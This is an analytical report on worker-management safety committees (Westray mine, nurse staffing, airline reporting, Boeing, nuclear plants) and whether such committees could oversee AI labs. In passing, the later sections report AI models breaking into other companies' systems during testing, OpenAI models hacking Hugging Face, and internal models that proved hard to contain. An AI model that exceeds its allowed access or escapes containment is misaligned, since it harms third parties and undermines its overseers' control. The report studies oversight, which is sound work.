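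The miners' safety representatives had found the danger. The fullest account of what they did is in the United Steelworkers of America's *Written Submissions* (1996) to the inquiry. The union was recruiting at Westray when the mine exploded and later represented the miners, so it was not neutral. Between October 1991 and April 1992, people on five safety walks through the mine reported too much coal dust and too little stonedusting, faulty gas detectors, fuel stored underground, and men working in tunnels that nobody had checked for gas. Many of these clearly broke the province's coal mining law. The reports went to the government's mine inspectors, and three officials testified that they had read some of them. The union says nobody in the mine safety division did anything as a result.

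The representatives couldn't make anyone spread stone dust. The underground manager had ordered a supervisor not to take men off production to do it, and another supervisor believed he would lose his job if he tried. The representatives also had no say over the mine's layout, mining method or machines, because the company had decided these before it hired the workforce. A miner could refuse a dangerous task, but the Steelworkers argued that at Westray this amounted to a "right to be unemployed". Someone else would do the task that day, and the miner would face the same order the next day.

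Carl Guptill's case showed other miners at Westray the risk of complaining. Guptill, who had been a safety representative at another mine, was hurt at Westray in December 1991. He complained to the Department of Labour about his injury and about gas, dust, poor ventilation and unqualified officials. Before anyone investigated, the director of mine safety told the mine's manager about the complaints and who had made them. Westray dismissed Guptill. The inquiry, whose findings the Government of Nova Scotia published in 1997, confirmed that officials gave the company his name, relied on statements the company had prepared, and removed mentions of the complaint from the minutes of a meeting. The inquiry thought this would have made it clear to the other miners that the inspectors wouldn't support them in a dispute with management.

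About six weeks after Guptill came forward, an inspector, Albert McLean, met three of the mine's safety representatives for an hour. According to the United Steelworkers of America, the representatives described much the same hazards as Guptill had, and McLean then wrote a memo that mentioned none of them. On 29 April 1992, he finally ordered the company to clean up and treat the coal dust immediately. He returned for about four hours on 6 May but didn't go underground to check, and the dust exploded three days later.

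The inquiry found that "the company clearly did not want an effective committee", and that the inspectors' passive approach ensured there wasn't one. Jack Noonan, the official in charge of workplace safety, took internal responsibility to mean that employers and miners were mainly responsible for safety, and that inspectors should train and persuade them. His interpretation left out the outside checks that Ham's version depended on.

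Westray looked respectable on paper. It had a safety policy in its employee handbook, a training programme, and a safety trophy that a national mining institute gave it a few weeks before the explosion. The Steelworkers asked the institute to withdraw the award, citing evidence that Westray had falsified accident reports. An outsider would have learned more by asking for records of who had fixed each hazard from the October safety walk, and when.

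Stronger powers alone might not have saved the miners. Even if a safety representative could have stopped work over the gas, as in Sweden, the matter would have gone to an inspector, probably McLean, who testified that he knew little about ventilation. The miners also had no union. An attempt to form one had failed by 20 votes in January 1992, and the labour board didn't certify the Steelworkers until June, a month after the explosion.

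### Advice that costs money

The New York State Public Employees Federation, a union of more than 57,000 professional and technical workers, had nearly everything that Westray's miners lacked. In 1985 it negotiated a system of joint committees with the state, covering individual workplaces, each agency and the whole state (Egarian, 1990, *Joint Committees*). More than 200 local committees met quarterly, inspected their sites and investigated accidents. In 1986, about 500 managers and 500 union members took a two-day course on running the committees. The contract also set aside money for safety.

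The local committees could settle small problems. Serious ones, especially expensive ones, went up to the state's Office of Employee Relations, where the committee members had little influence. Angela DeVito, an industrial hygienist who worked for the union, said the office "doesn't like to spend money". The office repeatedly turned down the union's ideas for using the safety budget, and less than a third of the $900,000 in the latest agreement was spent. The union ended up filing about seven formal complaints a month with the state's safety regulator over problems the committees hadn't fixed.

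Egarian also reports that the rate of injury and illness among these workers had risen to 15.3 per cent after five years. The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because a thousand newly trained people would probably notice and report more injuries, and Egarian gives no comparison with similar workers who had no committees. The unspent budget is stronger evidence, since the state had agreed to provide the money but wouldn't release most of it.

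The managers on the local committees may well have been sincere, but they couldn't commit the state to removing asbestos from a building, so their agreement had little effect once a repair became expensive. A committee at an AI lab would have the same problem if its management members were safety staff who couldn't delay a launch. Before joining such a committee, workers could reasonably ask how expensive a measure its managers can approve on their own.

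The committees may also have weakened the union. DeVito thought it had put its energy into the joint process and neglected its own organising. Members felt free to take part in joint activities but feared reprisals if they joined a union action on the same hazards. Egarian, who worked for another union, warns that when a committee disappoints its members, they lose confidence in the union as well.

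Mechanics employed by the state of Massachusetts got further. Their joint committee identified asbestos in brake linings as a serious hazard, organised training and wrote procedures. When the mechanics asked for equipment, the managers on the committee said there was no money. The mechanics then refused to work on brakes. After four months, management installed asbestos enclosures in every garage for a little over $15,000 and spent thousands more on respirators. The state could probably have found the $15,000 when the mechanics first asked.

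### Failures that are harder to see

When management picks the worker members, there may be no sign of trouble, whereas unanswered advice at least shows up in the minutes. Managers needn't have bad intentions, because most of them, asked to name a few sensible employees, will think of people they get on with. Those people owe their seats to management, and colleagues with a complaint may not trust them with it. Ontario avoids this by leaving the choice to the union or the workers, and American labour law treats some management-dominated committees as unlawful. Questioning the two sides of the committee separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because handpicked members would give answers similar to management's. It would be better to ask workers outside the committee, starting with whether they can name their representative and remember voting for one.

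A committee can lack data because the employer withholds it or because nobody has collected it. In New York, one of the proposals still waiting for the state's approval after five years was a computerised record of injuries and illnesses at each agency. More than 200 committees had been trying to prevent injuries without one. Safety walks at the Westray coal mine found that it had no barometer. Methane seeps out of abandoned workings faster when air pressure falls, and the pressure fell steadily for three days before the explosion. Access to all the company's records wouldn't have helped, because nobody took the readings. An AI lab's committee could likewise have full access to test results and still learn nothing about a capability the company hadn't tested for. The usual sign that data is missing is that the committee's minutes contain many opinions and hardly any measurements.

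Even with good data, committees tend to focus on small matters. Egarian complains that they too often work on insignificant issues "while glaring problems persist daily". A committee can deal with a blocked corridor within a week, which lets both sides report some progress, but ventilation may take years and a great deal of money, so the committee keeps postponing it. Some employers also restrict workers to small matters. WorkSafe's review describes schemes in which workers help decide details of individual tasks, often irrelevant ones, while managers keep the larger decisions.

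Morse and colleagues found fewer injuries where committees completed their action items quickly, but a committee can complete every item by never raising anything difficult. An outsider can check for this by comparing the committee's agenda with the workplace's worst recent injuries and near misses. If hardly any of them appear on the agenda, the committee is probably working on the wrong problems.

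Frightened workers and contented workers both make few complaints, so it is hard to tell them apart. At the Westray mine, managers regularly accompanied the inspectors underground, and the inquiry found that this discouraged miners from talking to the inspectors. A lack of complaints is a warning sign at a mine with repeated roof falls, though it would be reassuring at a quiet office. Worker seats on the committee that nobody wants to fill are also a warning sign at such a mine.

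Committees that exist only on paper seem to be common where employers benefit from having one, as with Pennsylvania's insurance discount. According to Egarian, a government survey of 3,000 committees in Ontario, six years after the province's law took effect, found extremely low compliance with the law's general provisions. The number of committees is therefore a very poor measure of how many are active.

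### The French merger

In France, a change in the law made safety committees less distinct. Employers with at least 50 staff used to have to set up a separate committee for health, safety and working conditions, which could hire outside experts at the employer's expense. In September 2017, the government merged these committees with works councils and staff delegates into a single social and economic committee. Employers had until the start of 2020 to make the change.

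Companies with at least 300 employees, and some especially hazardous sites, must still have a health and safety commission within the new committee. But only the full committee can give the formal opinions the law requires or appoint an expert. If it wants an expert to examine a major project, such as introducing new technology, it normally has to pay a fifth of the cost from its own budget.

There was a reasonable case for the merger, since the old bodies overlapped and a reorganisation that affects both jobs and safety is easier to discuss in one place. However, the official evaluation committee, hosted by the government think tank France Stratégie, reported in December 2021 that representatives were struggling with the wider range of subjects. It also found that representation had become more centralised and that representatives had often lost touch with individual sites, which made local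 health and safety problems harder to deal with.

Nobody seems to have established what the merger did to injury rates. The pandemic began within weeks of the deadline and changed both working conditions and the committees' work, so comparing the years before and after wouldn't isolate the merger's effect. The merger could still plausibly have harmed safety, because when the same few people have to deal with redundancies, company finances and ventilation, ventilation will often come last. The same could easily happen at an AI lab that gave responsibility for safety to a general staff council, whose members would also have to discuss pay, office policy and share sales.

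### Do committees shift the blame?

Some critics think that committees fail because they rest on a false assumption that workers and owners share the risks of production in a roughly comparable way. *Death by Consensus* (Tucker and Glasbeek, 1993) uses the Westray mine to attack this assumption, and the mine's finances support the argument. Curragh, the mine's owner, had put in very little of its own money, because the province lent it $12 million and the federal government guaranteed a loan of about $85 million. Taxpayers would have borne most of the financial loss if the mine failed, so the company's risk was not comparable to that of the miners, who could lose their lives.

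*Profits First, Safety Second* (2022) makes a similar case against Canada's whole safety system, which treats workers and employers as jointly responsible for safety although they have conflicting interests and unequal power. According to the paper, workplaces are safer than they were fifty years ago, but it is unclear how much the system contributed.

On this view, joint responsibility is convenient for employers because a manager can respond to an accident by asking why the workers, or their representatives, didn't prevent it. Tucker (1995), in *The Westray Mine Disaster and its Aftermath*, shows that employers were blaming workers long before there were committees. Around 1900, American mine operators attributed 99 per cent of accidents to the carelessness or wilful negligence of their men, without offering any data. Tucker argues that such explanations excuse both employers and governments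 because they treat the last event before a disaster as the most important one.

Tucker expected someone to blame the miners for the Westray explosion. The mine's manager, Gerald Phillips, did so, and a former premier of the province repeated the claim. The inquiry accepted that miners under pressure to produce coal had done dangerous things, but concluded that the mine would have exploded anyway. This episode supports only part of the criticism, because Phillips didn't need a committee to blame the miners.

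There is stronger evidence that committees can displace enforcement. In Nova Scotia, the Westray inquiry found it "abundantly clear" that the inspectorate had used internal responsibility to divert attention from its own duties. It was less sure whether inspectors had worked that way before the explosion or came up with the excuse afterward. The union for Ontario's inspectors told Egarian that the province cut the number of inspectors sharply within several years of the 1979 law, and that those who remained rarely issued orders. Instead, they sent disputes back to the joint committee, which had no power to order anything. The union has an interest in more inspectors, but its account fits what happened at Westray.

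Egarian goes further and says that Ontario's injury record got worse in the ten years after the law, with permanent disability claims more than doubling. Lewchuk and colleagues' comparison is better evidence of the law's effect because it was more careful, and it found that manufacturing accidents fell.

Even after Westray, the United Steelworkers of America argued for keeping joint committees. The union, which had taken part in the Ham commission, insisted that internal responsibility had always needed a vigorous public regulator. It noted that British Columbia combined the system with a detailed mining code and inspectors who had strong powers to enforce it. The Steelworkers and other groups, including the victims' families, asked for a rule that inspectors must investigate every written safety complaint in person and keep the complainant anonymous. Such a rule would have helped Guptill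 a good deal. The inquiry also kept a place for joint committees. According to the Government of Nova Scotia's list of recommendations, it recommended that a mine's committee regularly review its training.

Unions can supply some of the pressure themselves. A Philadelphia transit workers' union local with about 5,600 members won joint committees in 1989 after preparing to strike over safety. The local committees inspect worksites and meet monthly. When management won't act on a recommendation, the union files a grievance and takes it to fast-track arbitration, where an outsider decides. It also plans protests to inform the public. The chair of the union's safety committee told Egarian that members treat each meeting as a negotiation, with demands, a strategy and a spokesperson. He still wanted stricter government oversight, because Pennsylvania had no safety law for public employees and the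 union had no inspector to call.

The critics are right that a committee is a poor substitute for an inspector, but they haven't shown that workers would be safer without a committee. Without one, Westray's miners would still have faced the same managers and inspectors, and there would have been less written evidence of what both had ignored. But the Steelworkers' reply is more convincing for mines than for AI labs. The United States has no inspectorate for dangerous model capabilities, and the auditors promised under the White House Accord will work for the companies that hire them. For now, a committee at an American lab would have to get outside support from somewhere else.

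Someone with no committee experience could check for most of these failures by reading a few documents and talking privately with staff.

| Failure | Cause | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management picks the worker members | Managers choose people they find easy to work with | Staff can't name their representative or recall a vote | Secret ballot, or selection by the union |
| The committee lacks data | The employer withholds records or never collects them | Minutes contain opinions but few measurements | A right to see records and to request new tests |
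| Recommendations go unanswered | Managers on the committee can't approve large costs | Old items keep returning and the safety budget goes unspent | A deadline for replies, then a ruling by an outsider |
| Meetings drift to trivial matters | Cheap problems are easier to settle | The worst recent incidents aren't on the agenda | Begin each meeting with the most serious open hazard |
| Members fear retaliation | Management controls their jobs, and officials may reveal their names | Few complaints at a dangerous site, or empty worker seats | Confidential complaints and quick rulings on dismissals |
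| The committee exists only on paper | The employer benefits from having it, whether or not it works | Untrained members, and hazards with no record of repair | Inspectors who check the repairs themselves |
| Safety gets lost in a general staff body | A few representatives cover too many subjects | Safety comes last on the agenda and site visits stop | A separate committee with its own time and experts |

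## Do such committees protect people outside the workplace?

We can't infer from the injury studies how much good a joint committee would do at an AI lab. A press operator who reports a missing guard is protecting her own hands, whereas a researcher who reports that a model could help someone make a pathogen is mostly protecting strangers. Hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants are closer comparisons because some employees in all three have a formal role in protecting patients, passengers or neighbours, although the arrangements differ a good deal from Ontario's.

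### Nurse staffing committees

A nurse with eight patients will probably take longer than a nurse with four to notice that one of them is bleeding internally. Several American states therefore require hospitals to have a nurse staffing committee, which plans how many nurses each ward needs on each shift. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* counts eight such states, apart from those that fix nurse numbers by law. Six of the eight set the share of members who must be registered nurses, commonly half. The hospital usually makes the final decision. Under Washington State's 2008 law, for example, a chief executive who rejected the committee's plan had to explain why in writing, and Ontario employers have a roughly similar duty.

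A California law that took effect in 2004 requires the state's health department, rather than hospitals, to set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios for different hospital units, according to the American Nurses Association's *Staffing Legislation Landscape Report*. An intensive care nurse can have at most two patients, and a nurse on a general surgical ward at most five.

Other states only made hospitals publish their staffing levels, and most did nothing. Researchers compared these approaches using hospitals' answers to a national survey from 2003 to 2018. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that the data covered about 425 hospitals in California, 1,000 in seven states with committees, 325 in five states with public reporting, and 3,400 in states with no staffing law. After adjusting for other differences between hospitals and states, the researchers found that California's law had added about an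 hour of registered nurses' time per patient per day, and a quarter of an hour of nursing assistants' time. On a ward with 24 patients, the extra hour means one more registered nurse on each twelve-hour shift. Route Fifty (2021) reports that committees and public reporting had little to no effect on staffing.

This comparison is more useful than most of the factory studies because it includes thousands of hospitals with no staffing law. From 2004 to 2011, registered nurses' hours of care per patient on general wards rose by 22.9 per cent nationally, according to *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes*. Without such a comparison, a hospital that set up a committee in 2004 and checked its staffing again in 2011 would probably have credited the committee with an increase that was happening across the country.

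The study is limited because California is a single state and total hours can't show whether a committee moved nurses to the wards that needed them most. Some states have also strengthened their laws since 2018. Washington, for example, now expects hospitals to follow their staffing plans, so the results for the older, weaker committees may not apply to the new ones.

It is harder to establish whether California's extra nurses saved lives. In *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States*, Aiken, Sloane and colleagues combined a 2006 survey of 22,336 hospital nurses in California, Pennsylvania and New Jersey with patient outcome records. Nurses on California's medical and surgical wards had about two fewer patients each than those in the other two states. Aiken and colleagues estimated that matching California's staffing would have reduced deaths among surgical patients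 by 10.6 per cent in Pennsylvania and 13.9 per cent in New Jersey. But hospitals with more nurses may also have better surgeons or newer equipment. Research on California's hospitals found no evident change in length of stay or patient safety incidents after the law took effect. Hospitals in Queensland, Australia, that introduced ratios did have fewer deaths and shorter stays.

The ratios probably saved some patients by leading hospitals to employ more nurses. Committees that didn't have this effect can hardly have saved patients in the same way.

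The nurses on these committees had their own reasons to ask for more staff. They don't share a patient's risk of dying from a missed infection, but understaffing exhausts them, and they hurt their backs lifting people without help. More staff would also have been good for patients and nurses' unions, but the nurses still couldn't get it through a committee. A lack of motive is therefore unlikely to explain the failure. The committees could write a staffing plan, but in most cases they couldn't make the hospital pay for it.

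Hospitals object to nurse staffing ratios mainly because of cost. The California Hospital Association says the ratios are ineffective and require more money and staff, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *California's mandatory nurse staffing ratios*. Hospitals elsewhere fear they would have to cut services to pay for more nurses. Nerissa Black, a nurse in California, told Capital & Main that few other states had followed because "the hospital industry has a lot of money".

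There is also a reasonable argument for letting staff decide. When Minnesota considered a staffing bill in 2023, a nursing leader at a Park Nicollet hospital wrote to legislators that the bill would take real-time decisions away from bedside nurses and impose inflexible ratios (Park Nicollet, 2023). A fixed ratio doesn't adjust when three patients on a ward suddenly get worse. But flexibility is of little use to nurses if there is nobody to call in. Legislators dropped the staffing rules that May, after the Mayo Clinic threatened to take a large investment elsewhere unless it was exempted. Oregon, which had required staffing committees for years, wrote ratios into law in 2023 and left the committees to decide staffing in psychiatry.

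### A regulator on the committee

Under an Aviation Safety Action Program, airline employees report hazards and their own mistakes to an event review committee. The committee has one member each from the airline, the union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Airlines run separate programmes for pilots, mechanics, flight attendants and dispatchers.

Suppose a crew misreads a chart and descends 600 feet below the altitude that air traffic control assigned. Nobody is hurt, and perhaps nobody outside the cockpit notices. The captain files a report, normally within a day. The committee decides whether the report qualifies for the programme, works out what went wrong, and recommends a remedy, such as crew training or a clearer chart. If the committee accepts the report and the crew completes any training it recommends, the FAA doesn't fine the pilots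 or suspend their licences, and the airline doesn't use the report to discipline them. The protection doesn't cover crimes, drug or alcohol use, falsified reports or deliberate disregard for safety.

The three members decide by consensus, which means each can accept the result even if they would have chosen another. If they can't agree on what to do about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides. The union therefore can't protect a dangerous pilot, but the FAA has to listen to one of the pilot's colleagues, who knows the job, before it acts.

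The FAA gives up some of its power to punish and in return learns about mistakes it would otherwise never hear of. An Ontario inspector can read a joint committee's minutes afterwards, whereas the FAA's member attends the committee's discussion of the problem and votes on what to do.

It's hard to tell how many accidents these programmes have prevented. Airline deaths in the United States fell a lot after the FAA published its first guidance on them in 1997, but in the same period airlines installed much better systems to warn pilots about mountains and other aircraft. In 2009, the inspector general of the Department of Transportation concluded that the FAA wasn't getting the programme's full benefit, partly because it had too little access to the reports to analyse national trends. He also worried that some employees might be using the programme as an amnesty. The case for the programme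 rests mostly on the reports themselves. If forty crews misread the same chart, someone can redraw it before the error causes a crash, but only if the crews were willing to admit their mistake.

The programmes are voluntary, so either side can let one lapse. American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 after the airline and the union failed to agree on renewing it.

Pilots share almost all of their passengers' risk because they are on the same aircraft. Mechanics and dispatchers mostly don't, but the FAA offers them much the same terms for reporting safety problems, which suggests it doesn't think people need to be in danger themselves to report.

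An event review committee can get a chart or a training course changed fairly cheaply. It has much less influence over problems that are expensive to fix, such as fatigue, because giving pilots more rest means employing more pilots. An FAA regulation required passenger airlines to follow stricter rest rules from 2014. The FAA excluded cargo airlines on the grounds that the cost would exceed the benefit, although cargo pilots also get tired and fly over the same cities.

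### Boeing and its engineers

Passengers also depend on the people who built their aircraft, who may never fly on it. Boeing now has an event review committee for its factory workers, which reviews concerns that employees submit through the company's internal reporting channel, Speak Up. Its members come from Boeing, the FAA and a district of the machinists' union that represents more than 30,000 production workers. Bloomberg News' *Boeing Working With Union, FAA to Review Employee Safety Reports* (2024) reports that the three began working together in 2023, before a panel blew off a 737-9 in flight in January 2024.

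Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024) says that the committee follows the airline model. It also says that Speak Up received over 500 per cent more reports in the first two months of 2024 than a year earlier, and calls this a sign of progress. That may be right, but a panel falling off an aircraft would also give people more to report, and more reason to think that somebody would listen. A panel of experts that the FAA had appointed finished its review of Boeing's safety culture in the same two months. In IFPTE's *SPEEA Welcomes FAA Report on Boeing Safety Culture; Calls for Change*, the engineers' union said the review reflected the reality that people who see problems are afraid to mention them because it might damage their careers. (One of the union's own directors was on the panel.)

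The Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA), a union, wanted the same arrangement for its members. On 31 January 2024 it proposed a three-party programme with Boeing and the FAA, and it said that Boeing's counter-offer would have severely restricted the programme (SPEEA, 2024).

In August 2026, Boeing offered a contract that included a weaker version. A letter in the draft contract published by SPEEA (2026) commits Boeing and the union to "review and implement" a "Bi-Party" event review committee, "tailored to the operational needs of The Boeing Company", by 30 June 2027. The letter doesn't mention a seat for the FAA or specify who decides if they disagree. SPEEA's *2026 Prof and Tech Contract Summary* (2026) describes the committee as similar to an Aviation Safety Action Program and a way for members to raise safety issues without fear of reprisal. Without the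 FAA, though, it would be closer to an ordinary joint committee.

The members rejected that offer. *Engineers reach new agreement with Boeing* (McIntosh, 2026) reports that within three weeks the company offered higher pay and tighter limits on compulsory overtime for the professional unit. The revised contracts covered all 17,000 members, and IFPTE's *SPEEA Professional Unit and Technical Unit Members Agree to Four-Year Collective Bargaining* says both units had ratified them by 1 October. It isn't clear whether the revised contracts kept the committee, though neither side had an obvious reason to drop it.

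Some Boeing engineers have a formal duty to the public. The FAA lets them check designs on its behalf, but Boeing still pays them and reviews their performance. In April 2024, their union, SPEEA, accused Boeing of retaliating against two of these engineers, who had pressed the company to redo some of its safety analysis and then received bad performance reviews. According to SPEEA (2024), one left and the other complained through Boeing's Speak Up program. Boeing told him that it had sent the FAA a report, as the rules required, but that his case did not meet the legal definition of interference or retaliation, and it closed the complaint. It then refused to show the union the report. Boeing denied retaliating.

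The Columbian's *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says* reports that the FAA had introduced rules against "undue pressure" on such engineers in 2022. Those rules require Boeing to monitor, report and investigate interference with its own staff. Even if Boeing handled this case perfectly, an engineer deciding whether to object to a design would notice that Boeing had investigated the complaint against itself. The evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI labs would avoid this problem if the government employed them and wrote their performance reviews.

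### Nuclear plants and their regulator

Most American nuclear plants have an employee concerns programme, a small office outside the normal chain of command that investigates workers' complaints, confidentially where possible. Unlike a joint committee, it has no elected members, and its investigators work for the company. But workers can also complain directly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which keeps inspectors permanently at every operating plant and can penalise an employer for retaliation.

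An internal channel can do little when management doesn't want to listen, as happened at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut in the 1990s. George Galatis, an engineer there, found that the plant was moving all of its hot fuel into a storage pool sooner after shutdown than its licence allowed. This shortened each refuelling, and every day the reactor was idle cost the company about $500,000 in replacement electricity. Galatis raised the problem inside the company for a long time before he took it to the NRC in 1995. NRC staff had already known about the practice for years.

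After the case became a national scandal, the NRC ordered the company to hire an outside firm to oversee how it treated employees who raised concerns. By then all three of Millstone's reactors had shut down, and the company needed the NRC's approval to restart them. One restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never did. The company began to take its engineers seriously when ignoring them no longer saved money and instead kept its reactors idle.

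A regulator can also give way to concerns about cost. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks around the top of the reactor. The owner wanted to wait for its next planned refuelling, and the NRC settled on mid-February. After the plant shut down, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had agreed to wait largely to spare the owner expense.

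An NRC employee who thinks the agency has made a wrong safety decision can also file a written objection, called a differing professional opinion. A panel of three, one of them chosen from names the employee suggests, reviews the objection and reports to a senior manager, who decides in writing. The employee can appeal that decision to the top of the agency.

Michael Peck, who had been an NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner proved that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his objection and then his appeal, and the plant kept running. Peck may have been wrong, so the outcome doesn't show that the procedure failed. He got a reasoned answer from people who had to study his argument, which is more than Anthropic promises the employees who comment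 on its draft Risk Reports.

Not everyone at the NRC trusts the procedure. In 2016, seven of its engineers petitioned the agency as private citizens over a fault in plants' electrical systems. Some employees who filed differing opinions say they received worse performance reviews afterwards. These are their own accounts, but they resemble what the Boeing engineers described, and in both cases the people who objected had very little to gain from being right.

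### What seems to protect outsiders

| Arrangement | Did staff share the risk? | Was a regulator in the room? | What happened when safety cost money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse staffing committees | Partly, through exhaustion and injury | No | Most hospitals hired no more nurses than they would have anyway |
| Airline event review committees | Pilots did, mechanics mostly didn't | Yes, with a vote | Large costs such as pilots' rest needed a regulation |
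| Nuclear employee concerns programmes | Partly, since staff work at the plant | No, but inspectors are on site | Millstone's managers resisted until they needed permission to restart |
| Differing opinions at the NRC | Hardly at all | The staff are the regulator | Diablo Canyon kept running after the agency rejected the objection |

Whether workers share the risk matters less than one might expect. Nurses had strong personal reasons to want more staff, but their committees achieved almost nothing. Peck filed his objection after he had stopped working at Diablo Canyon. People do speak up for strangers, at least in professions that train them to see it as their job. This may not hold for AI researchers, whose pay and beliefs differ from a government inspector's.

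An outside body with the power to settle the matter seems to make more difference. California's health department could make hospitals hire nurses, the NRC could keep Millstone shut, and the FAA's committee member can end a deadlock. This fits the evidence from Sweden and Australia, where a representative's objection goes quickly to an inspector if the employer disputes it. Such outside power matters even more when the harm would fall on outsiders, because patients and passengers can't refuse to do the work and usually don't know that anyone has objected. Davis-Besse and the tired cargo pilots show that having a regulator isn't enough. But none of these cases gives much reason to think staff and management can reliably protect outsiders by themselves once protection becomes expensive.

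The airline programmes also protect a reporting pilot against both the employer and the FAA, either of which could end the pilot's career. Rules protected Boeing's engineers, but their managers still wrote their performance reviews. An AI researcher who reports a problem might face a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement as well as dismissal, and a committee that only got the lab to promise not to fire people for reporting wouldn't protect them from the lawsuit.

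No patient or passenger has a seat on any of these bodies, and staff are an imperfect substitute. Tired nurses make more mistakes, but many nurses like twelve-hour shifts because they get more days off, so a committee of nurses and managers could agree to keep the long shifts. In an airline programme, the FAA's member can object on the public's behalf. Nobody would currently have that role at an American AI lab, so a committee there would start out closer to the two-party version in Boeing's August offer than to the airline model.

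### Hazards that nobody understands yet

A lab's staff may not recognise a dangerous capability when they see it, and nobody can write a rule for how persuasive or how skilled at hacking a model may safely be. Nursing and aviation have clearer standards. California could set nurse-to-patient ratios because everyone knew roughly what too few nurses looked like, and a pilot knows which altitude the controller assigned.

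Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people exaggerate this difference. They say the risks behind disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle were well known beforehand, and that organisations failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. Some of the engineers who worked on Challenger knew that its rubber seals could fail in the cold. Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new system in the 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that the system had performed well in a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about. Kroll and colleagues see the same conditions in AI companies, including a constant rush and a culture of "no bad news". They want senior safety roles and rewards for habitual critics, which a joint committee could help with.

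Their argument is persuasive for much of what goes wrong at a lab, because skipped tests, weak passwords and launch dates that nobody dares to move are familiar problems. Even the incidents in which models at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into other companies' systems during testing look like problems that programmes like the airlines' could handle. If staff at the first lab had reported its early near misses to a body shared by all the labs, the third lab might have tightened its test environment before its own incident.

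But the claim that the risks were known relies partly on hindsight. After a disaster, investigators look for an engineer who warned of it, and they usually find one. They don't search the files of projects that went well, where engineers may have given equally confident warnings about things that never happened. A committee has to decide which warnings to act on without knowing which will prove right, and it would have very little past experience with new AI capabilities to guide it. Kroll and colleagues also reject treating AI itself, or hypothetical future systems, as the source of a disaster, so their lessons aren't meant for the cases that most worry people like Coxon.

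One of their examples comes closer to those cases. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, relied on software for safety checks that earlier models had done with hardware. It gave several patients massive overdoses, and Kroll and colleagues describe how overconfidence in the design led people to discount the incidents. The manufacturer insisted that the machine couldn't have caused them. At a cancer centre in Texas, the hospital's physicist and the machine's operator, who worked with it every day, kept trying until they reproduced the fault, which appeared only when the operator corrected the settings very quickly. By then the machine had given fatal overdoses to two of the centre's patients.

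## Would lab employees use these powers for safety?

The physicist and the operator in Texas had seen patients get hurt, so they needed no persuading to keep looking for the fault. Lab employees on a joint committee would often have to act on weaker evidence and oppose a launch that their colleagues had spent months preparing and hoped to profit from. Many lab employees said publicly in 2026 that they were worried about AI, but that doesn't show that they would vote to delay their own company's model.

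### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI progress, in case the world needs them. More than 1,100 people signed on the first day, and the total soon reached 1,224, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

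He quotes a rough count that puts signatures at about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff on LinkedIn, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Many people who agreed with the statement had probably not seen it yet, so these are minimum levels of support.

But management signed the letter too, which weakens it as evidence about a joint committee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did several of the company's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed it. An Anthropic researcher who signed was agreeing with the chief executive. Worker representatives would make the most difference when they disagreed with the chief executive, and we can learn very little about those cases from the letter.

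The signatories also disagreed with each other. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some left comments, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied. One Anthropic employee didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, while another saw nothing to lose from slowing down collectively. An OpenAI roboticist wanted the United States to keep its lead. A colleague who works on misalignment thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Mowshowitz thinks the wording was deliberately broad so that all these people could sign, which was sensible for a petition, but on a committee they would have to vote on a particular model.

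Many of them also believe that no company can safely slow down alone. A representative who holds this view might vote to release a model that worries her because she expects a competitor to release a similar one next month anyway.

Of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's list, 267 signed anonymously. Some may just value their privacy, but almost a quarter of signatories withheld their names from a statement that senior management supports, so committee elections should probably use secret ballots.

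### Resignations and private doubts

Resigning is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter. Jacob Coxon signed the July letter and left Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

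These departures are good evidence that some employees will put safety ahead of their careers, but we can't infer much about the views of thousands of colleagues from three or four well-known resignations.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many employees still at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, after the models proved difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and those who knew most about the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

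This is closer to the disagreement a joint committee would have to handle, since it concerns particular models and sets staff against management. It is unclear how many people "many" refers to. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 16,000 employees in July, according to LinkedIn, and satisfied employees rarely contact reporters. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company may hold back even when this is costly. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

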